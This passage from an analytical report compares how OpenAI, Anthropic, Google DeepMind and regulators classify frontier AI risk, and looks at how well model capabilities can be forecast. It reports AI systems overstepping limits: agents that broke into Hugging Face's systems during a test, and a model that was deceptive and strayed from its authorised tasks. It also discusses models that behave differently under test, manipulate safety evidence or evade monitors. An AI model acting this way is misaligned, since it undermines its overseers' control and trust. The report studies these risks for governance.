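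The inference also doesn't help once a model has crossed the threshold. The model's safety then depends on what users ask of it, whether the safeguards hold and what it does when nobody is directing it, all of which the developer has to forecast. The frameworks therefore deal with behaviour mostly for models that developers have already classed as dangerous.

### OpenAI's High and Critical classes

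OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds for each. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A "Critical" capability creates a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

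Both classes have the same minimum for severe harm, so they differ partly in novelty. For cyber-attacks, OpenAI's reason is that new methods are "unpredictable and scarce". Poor scenario knowledge can thus raise a model's class, although OpenAI does not score it separately. Here, the attack's targets are the ones who cannot predict it. The developer may have expected the model to be capable of an attack that surprises a bank's security staff.

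At an earlier stage, poor knowledge has the opposite effect. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would reach the minimum for severity.
- People could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI puts capabilities that fail a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm into "research categories", where it studies the threat and tries to develop tests. These include a model's ability to act alone over long periods, its tendency to behave differently in tests than in real use, and its tendency to undermine safeguards. They also include help with nuclear weapons, which OpenAI says it cannot fully study outside a classified setting.

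A danger can therefore go without a formal threshold because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI can reasonably defend this, since staff could not enforce a threshold without a test. Under the US military's rule for software, by contrast, the contractor must record a higher risk if the required evidence is missing. OpenAI partly covers unmeasured dangers with other requirements. If a model can act alone over long periods and is High or Critical in a tracked category, staff must write a report on safeguards against misalignment. If they find that a model tends to undermine safeguards, the safeguards must work despite that tendency.

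An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers likelihood when it decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It looks at the ways severe harm could occur in the proposed deployment, how well each safeguard works and how much risk other companies' models already create. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no maximum probability.

For the danger that a model causes harm by itself, OpenAI lists five claims that staff might make: the model cannot act alone, it applies human values even in new situations, it reliably follows instructions, monitors would catch it, or it has no access to anything it could damage. The second and third claims are forecasts of behaviour. The second is especially demanding because it covers situations unlike any in the tests.

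### How Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly commit sabotage. The fourth covers automating research, especially AI research.

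Whether a model crosses the sabotage threshold depends on its use as well as its capability. The same model could be below the threshold if it only answers customers' questions and above it if it helps to train its successor and reviews the evidence on that successor's safety. The US military's control categories also change with the software's role.

Anthropic estimates risk in "Risk Reports", which it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards, then say whether the benefits justify the total risk. Anthropic (2026) writes on its policy updates page that these reports quantify risk, but the policy does not prescribe a probability scale or set a maximum.

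Evidence about propensities becomes more important as models improve. Anthropic expects developers to argue at first mainly that a model could not carry out serious sabotage. When they can no longer show this, they will probably need some combination of restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model has no propensity to deceive or sabotage. Once AI systems do much of a company's research, analysts must also consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. This is a problem of scenario knowledge, because the data behind every other estimate may then be unreliable.

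Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a numerical margin to allow for poor predictions of model capabilities. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Its tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer below each threshold. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that just satisfies the buffer would need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. At the next test it has four times as much, so it would still need a further 1.5-fold increase (6 ÷ 4).

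To apply this buffer, testers must predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its methods did not allow it to make such predictions confidently. In one domain, staff had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Anthropic replaced the sixfold rule with a request for informal estimates. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had led it to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. It considered the danger minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

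Anthropic removed the margin meant to cover unpredictable progress because it could not predict progress well enough to calculate the margin. There was a case for removing it, since a number without evidence behind it can create false confidence. But less reliable forecasts are normally a reason for a wider margin, and an informal estimate gives outsiders little to check.

Capability thresholds can be hard to define, too. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles, with two years' normal progress made in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026. In the July revision, it decided that the threshold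 would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In one case, Anthropic responded to this kind of doubt by committing to extra reporting. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

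The requirements attached to a class have also changed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it is developing.

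### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind defines two kinds of capability level. At a "critical" level, a model without safeguards may create a heightened risk of severe harm. At a "tracked" level, which the company added in April 2026, the possible harm is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind (2025) says the aim is to address risks in proportion to their severity. A model reaches either kind of level through its capabilities, and the severity of the possible harm determines which kind it is.

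The definitions also include likelihood. For instance, a model reaches the critical level for cyber-attacks if its help is enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends partly on probability, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for it.

Because capabilities are hard to predict, Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the critical level is 80 points on some test and models gain up to 15 points between assessments. An alert at 65 points is then early enough. If models start gaining up to 25 points, staff have to lower the alert to 55 or test more often. Google DeepMind provides for both responses but does not publish how far below the critical level it sets its alerts.

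Staff may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. Such a change is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but allowing it makes the rule hard for outsiders to enforce. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

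Of the three frameworks, Google DeepMind's has the clearest behavioural condition, which applies to a tracked level called "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that staff cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Before releasing such a model, or using it internally in a high-risk way, Google DeepMind must show either that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

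A model with this capability can therefore pass based on evidence of its behaviour. However, staff can continue developing the model without meeting either condition, and good safeguards can make up for worrying propensities. At the higher levels, where models speed up or automate AI research, staff consider propensities as one of several factors when assessing the remaining risk.

When Google DeepMind assesses the risk of misuse, it considers how likely people are to attempt it, how likely the safeguards are to fail, past incidents, the size of the release and what other companies' models already offer. It also considers people's ability to respond. For example, it doesn't recommend tighter security against theft of a highly manipulative model, partly because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly.

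### OpenAI's changes in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that staff could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This was the first Critical case under OpenAI's framework. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI isolated the model's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements.

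On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework itself. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. It was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, until it had more evidence of alignment. The company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

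OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody had been monitoring the model responsible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had based its decision about monitoring on a forecast of the model's capability, so when the forecast was wrong, the safeguard was missing. Pachocki's advice was to "expect the unexpected", which is difficult to follow if each safeguard starts only when staff expect a particular danger.

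On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some answers in training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

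All this evidence concerns capability, but the model's behaviour also affected the decision to release it. OpenAI required safeguards against criminals using Astra and against Astra itself taking unauthorised actions. To guard against unauthorised actions, staff tested whether Astra respected restrictions and stayed within its assigned task, and they added monitoring that could stop it. They concluded that these measures, together with the protections against misuse, reduced the risk enough for release.

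In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached the Critical level. The framework also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Instead, OpenAI paused some training and continued smaller work under tighter controls, then announced at the same time that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI can reply that it specified the safeguards during August, but *Path to Astra* describes the protections for one model and does not set a general standard by which outsiders could judge the next one.

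Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. It wanted developers to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI doubted that they could yet be as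 rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its 18 November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, includes alignment tests among the steps for using a model inside the company.

### Is alignment testing a second axis?

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI now has a behavioural condition for releasing its most capable models. Jain shelved the model because of its behaviour, not because it was too capable. But unlike an axis in a two-axis scheme, this condition does not give every model a separate published class.

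The condition also measures propensity, which is different from predictability. Suppose two models each try to get around a restriction in 2 out of 100 tests. One does it only when its task is impossible, and the other does it without any pattern that testers can find. They have the same propensity but differ in failure foresight. The first model's owner can screen out impossible tasks or stop the model when it gets stuck, but the second model's owner has to guard against a violation at any time.

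Propensity is closer to likelihood, because how often a model breaks rules helps determine how often it causes harm. OpenAI's capability thresholds were meant to avoid the need to estimate likelihood, but by adding alignment tests to them, OpenAI has brought part of that estimate back.

OpenAI addresses predictability through the amount of evidence it demands. Suppose a model breaks no rules in 300 independent tests. By the formula used earlier for test driving, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300) at 95% confidence, even if the tests match real use exactly. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 violations in a million tasks. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, staff would need about 300,000 tests without a violation. No number of tests is enough if the model behaves differently when tested.

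OpenAI's new approach comes closest to scoring predictability in its requirement for "stronger evidence" and its decision to tighten controls when staff could not rule out a Critical capability. Neither has a published standard yet, such as a minimum number of tests or a maximum rate of violations. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. This could make protections against misuse easier to compare, but it would not cover a model that breaks rules without being asked to.

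### Developers that use a grid

Some other developers use frameworks closer to an ordinary risk matrix. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, considers the likelihood and severity of harm in the setting where a customer will use the model. The chipmaker NVIDIA defines risk by likelihood, severity and controllability, much as the car industry does. The South Korean company Naver has a matrix for misuse, but its axes are the purpose of the system and the need for safety measures. None of these schemes has an axis for how predictable a model's behaviour is.

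NVIDIA's third factor comes closest to predictability, since it includes whether people can detect a problem. But like the car industry's score, it measures the chance of recovery, not whether people could have foreseen the problem.

Developers also differ in how firmly they plan for the unexpected. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 explain how the company will update its policy, but only nine address how often to test models, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven address how to draw out a model's full abilities.

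### How the frameworks score as risk management

The most detailed grading of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The benchmark that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025 closely resembles the risk analysis that capability thresholds were meant to avoid. A developer first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses measurable signs of danger, such as a test score, and pairs each with a required level of protection. The developer must use a risk model to explain why that protection keeps the risk below the limit. It also adds a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly.

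Measured against this, Anthropic did best with 34% and Cohere worst with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated the "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice of the 12 on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
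| Risk analysis and evaluation, including limits on acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Developers' best existing practices are weakest in risk analysis. A company could improve its governance a lot by copying its competitors, but it would find less to copy when setting limits on risk and the thresholds that should follow from them. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. They often defined their limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that people are still developing.

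Most developers also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They concentrated on fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and had no process for detecting threats outside them. Better tests within those categories would not fix this weakness in scenario knowledge. Vague commitments also made it hard to predict what the companies themselves would do.

Low scores do not prove that a company is careless, because Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Siméon Campos, the lead author of the benchmark, also co-wrote the study, so a developer with a different idea of good risk management could fairly object to the standard. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's tracked levels. Its evidence about probability is still strong,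 because a reader can check whether a framework contains a numerical limit. The current frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not set a maximum probability of severe harm.

Other researchers have suggested describing risks in more detail instead of assigning them to a class. In a 2025 paper, Ze Shen Chin compared six catastrophic AI risks on seven dimensions: intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. The first three cover whether someone means to cause the harm, whether the harm comes from an AI system's skill or its mistakes, and whether a person or an AI system causes it. Such a description can help a team build scenarios, which improves scenario knowledge, but it does not show a developer which models need stronger safeguards.

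### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act uses the traditional definition of risk, a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category based on high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can therefore classify a model before anyone has estimated the probability of a particular harm.

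The European Commission published the details in a code of practice in July 2025. Developers do not have to sign it, but Stelling and colleagues explain that signing is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signatories must supply a framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk. For each systemic risk, they define tiers in terms of capabilities and may also use propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached.

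The code requires much of what the developers' own thresholds leave out. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and may present the result as a matrix, a score or a probability distribution. They must also estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far, which is a forecast of capability. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for the limits of their tests, the possible failure of safeguards and later improvements in the model.

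The code includes model behaviour among its sources of risk. Its list of propensities includes deception, resistance to changes in goals, and a lack of reliable performance. Reliable performance overlaps with run-to-run consistency, but the code does not make it a separate score. A developer can use a model's unreliability to adjust the estimated probability of harm or add it to the definition of a tier. Two developers could therefore both follow the code but treat the same behavioural variance differently.

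California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The law's severity threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

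A risk counts under the definition only if it is "foreseeable". In law, this usually means that a reasonable person could have anticipated the general kind of harm, not necessarily its time, method or victim. After the events of 2026, a developer could hardly call an AI cyber-attack unforeseeable. But a harm that nobody could have anticipated falls outside the definition, however severe it is. Like OpenAI's requirement for a plausible causal path, the definition covers a risk only if something is known about how the harm could happen.

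The limit is reasonable because punishing a company for failing to plan for something unimaginable would be unfair and would not help it plan. But the rule can also give a developer a reason not to look for unknown risks. A separate duty to search for them would reduce that incentive, but most developers scored near zero on this kind of commitment. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they deal with risks from models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

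The law also requires developers to report some kinds of model behaviour. For example, they must report when a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These reports do not change the model's class, but over time they could give assessors of new models some of the data they lack on how often such behaviour occurs.

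Anthropic and OpenAI address the legal rules in documents separate from their own safety frameworks. Anthropic keeps its own broad definition of catastrophic risk and deals with the Californian definition elsewhere. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The law can therefore require OpenAI to assess a risk that does not meet its own criteria for tracking.

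The schemes all take some account of both questions, but at different points in the decision:

| Scheme | What sets the class | Where likelihood comes in | Where predictability comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | Capability, with novelty helping to separate High from Critical | Judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient | Tracks only measurable risks; treats test results as a lower bound |
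| OpenAI's practice since August 2026 | As above | As above, with alignment tests before release | Stricter controls when staff cannot rule out a Critical capability; more evidence of alignment during training |
| Anthropic | Capability and, for sabotage, how people use the model | Risk Reports, without a fixed maximum | New reports every three to six months; checks for manipulated evidence |
| Google DeepMind | Capability, with severity separating tracked from critical levels | Assessment of the risk left after safeguards, including propensities | Alert thresholds below critical levels |
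| Benchmark used by Stelling and colleagues | Measurable signs of risk, tied to a stated limit | Limit expressed as probability and severity | Safety margins and a search for unknown risks |
| EU code of practice | Capability tiers, with propensities optional | Estimate of probability and severity for each systemic risk | Safety margins and forecasts of when models will exceed the current tier |
| California's SB 53 | Fixed minimum for harm; developers set their own capability thresholds | The risk must be "material" | Only "foreseeable" risks count |

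## Whether a new model's capabilities can be foreseen

Capability foresight means forecasting what a future model will be able to do. Developers need it to estimate when a future model will exceed the highest capability tier reached so far, as the EU's code of practice asks. Anthropic also needed it for its sixfold safety margin, which it gave up because it could not make such forecasts with confidence.

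### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers use examples and reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. The pretraining loss measures the model's error at the first of these tasks. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next, its loss over n tokens is

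L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If those probabilities rise to 1/2, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

In 2020, the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power of the computing power C used in training:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^α

Researchers find the constants C₀ and α by fitting the curve to models they already have. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Similar formulas hold for the size of the model and the amount of data. Later versions add a constant for the lowest loss any model could reach, because no model can predict every word of a text.

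The curve is useful because small models are cheap to train. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss, made from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, from models that used at most a thousandth. But on a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

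According to the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), average performance over many tasks improved fairly predictably with scale, but nobody could reliably predict which new capabilities a larger model would gain.

New capabilities are hard to foresee partly because a model can gain one with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a hard sum, and that a model learns to do such sums, raising the probability it assigns to those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its loss on each one falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.000045, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

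### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Jason Wei and colleagues made this problem famous in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² calculations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³, so neither company could have used the other's results to predict when its own models would improve.

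In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose that an answer is n tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. If the marker gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the model's score is pⁿ:

| Accuracy per token (p) | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Whole answer right, 100 tokens |
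|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically 0 |
| 80% | 11% | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the model had been improving all along. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the GPT-3 models' scores improved smoothly. The researchers also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

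This explains many sudden jumps well, and Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that loss on some tasks improved while accuracy stayed flat. However, it is less useful for classifying risk. A program that exploits a software flaw usually has to be right in every part, so a smooth rise in partly correct programs can still bring a sudden rise in working ones. Forecasting p instead of the final score helps only if the forecast is very accurate. For a 100-token answer, a developer who expects 98% accuracy per token will forecast a score of 13%, but if the accuracy turns out to be 99%, the score will be 37%.

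The choice of scoring method does not explain every sudden gain in ability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when they used continuous scores. A developer who knew that value could use the loss to predict when the ability would appear. But finding the value requires a model whose loss is already below it, so this method cannot predict the ability in the first model to gain it.

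### Forecasting test scores

Researchers have since tried to predict scores directly, usually by forecasting a model's loss on the text of a test and then converting the loss into a score. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) did this for two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using a set of small models that took 1% as much computing power to train. Their forecasts were within two percentage points of the real scores on four multiple-choice tests, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

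Those errors are small enough for the predictions to be useful, but other studies suggest that such accuracy is not typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalyzed published data and found predictable scaling only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. By giving small models extra training on a task they could not yet do, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) could sometimes predict whether a model with up to four times as much computing power would be able to do it. That is still short of the sixfold range that Anthropic's old margin required.

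Similar methods have begun to work for reinforcement learning. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of a training run and used them to predict the results of a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time. But they measured success on problems like those in the training, so the curve could not show what else the model might learn to do.

Outsiders cannot train a series of smaller models using the developer's methods, so they have to forecast from public results. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons, then uses that rating to predict its scores as an agent. It forecast that at the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Anthropic had reported about 81%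 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was about six points too high, which is a good result for an outsider forecasting a year ahead.

A broader measure is easier to predict than a single test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used a formula to predict the scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The formula used only each model's release date and pretraining loss. Its R² was 0.90, meaning that its squared errors were 90% smaller than if it had predicted the average score for every model. R² works like the predictability scale defined earlier. But Ivanov fitted the formula to the same 19 models, so a forecast for a new one would probably be worse. Even within the sample, the typical error was about a third of the typical difference between a model's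 score and the average.

### Steady trends and their breaks

A well-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon of any model was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months.

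Forecasts that extended this line were at first only slightly too slow. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four leading models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached their predicted task lengths one to three months early. By November 2026, the error was much larger. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon at 27 hours. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time would have given about seven hours by then and 27 hours only in about December 2027. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but after 20 months the old trend was about a year behind.

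The horizon is also a much better guide to some abilities than to others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. A forecaster who expected a 27-hour horizon in programming to carry over to judgement would have greatly overestimated the models' judgement.

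Other broad measures also follow a fairly straight line that occasionally bends. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that this speedup came from a change at one company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's line was roughly straight before and after its bend.

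The forecast from here depends on what caused the second break. If Anthropic was just late in adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, its new rate of progress may hold steady. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase, in which case progress could keep accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A capability threshold 12 months away at the old rate would be between four and nine months away at the new one.

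Google DeepMind's internal capability index, by contrast, had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Its staff could plan for both causes, but outsiders who knew only the earlier scores could not.

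### Wrong dates and unimagined abilities

Forecasters have made larger errors on specific questions. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other subjects, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had been more optimistic than most about AI progress, but he had predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

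A miss of 62 points is very large, but it is an error about timing. Every forecaster knew what the problems were and could imagine a model that solved them. Developers can allow for such errors by testing often and setting alerts well below their thresholds, as Google DeepMind does. In this case the alert would have had to be very low, because a company that started preparing safeguards only when a model reached half the dangerous score might have had just a few months to finish.

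Alerts do not help with an ability that nobody has thought to test. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and an existing OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to the model. Its developers had measured its arithmetic without knowing that a short instruction would improve it so much. The UK government also noted that users had often discovered surprising capabilities after release. Developers can underestimate even a finished model that they are testing themselves, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach.

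A forecaster's record includes only questions that somebody asked, so it leaves out this second kind of error. Todd's forecasters could have been right about every question and still missed an important ability. Their record is evidence about how well people predict progress on known tests, and it probably overstates how well they foresee capabilities in general.

### A speed limit based on perplexity

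In November 2026, the question of what loss can predict became a practical one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity to compare companies' models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss:

perplexity = e^L

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's leaders made a broader appeal for agreed limits, with safeguards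 before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI also published perplexity figures for 13 of its models on code that they had not seen in training. The figures are logarithms, since perplexity itself cannot be less than 1, and they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Someone extrapolating the old trend would have predicted a fall of about 0.017 over the nine months to November, whereas the new rate gives 0.117.

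That break is consistent with the scaling laws, which forecast the loss for a given amount of computing power, data and method, but not when a company will use more computing power or find a better method. OpenAI's staff knew what they were about to train, so they could have foreseen at least some of the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape partly reflects how OpenAI measured it, since newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference for open models, but OpenAI's own test set was small.

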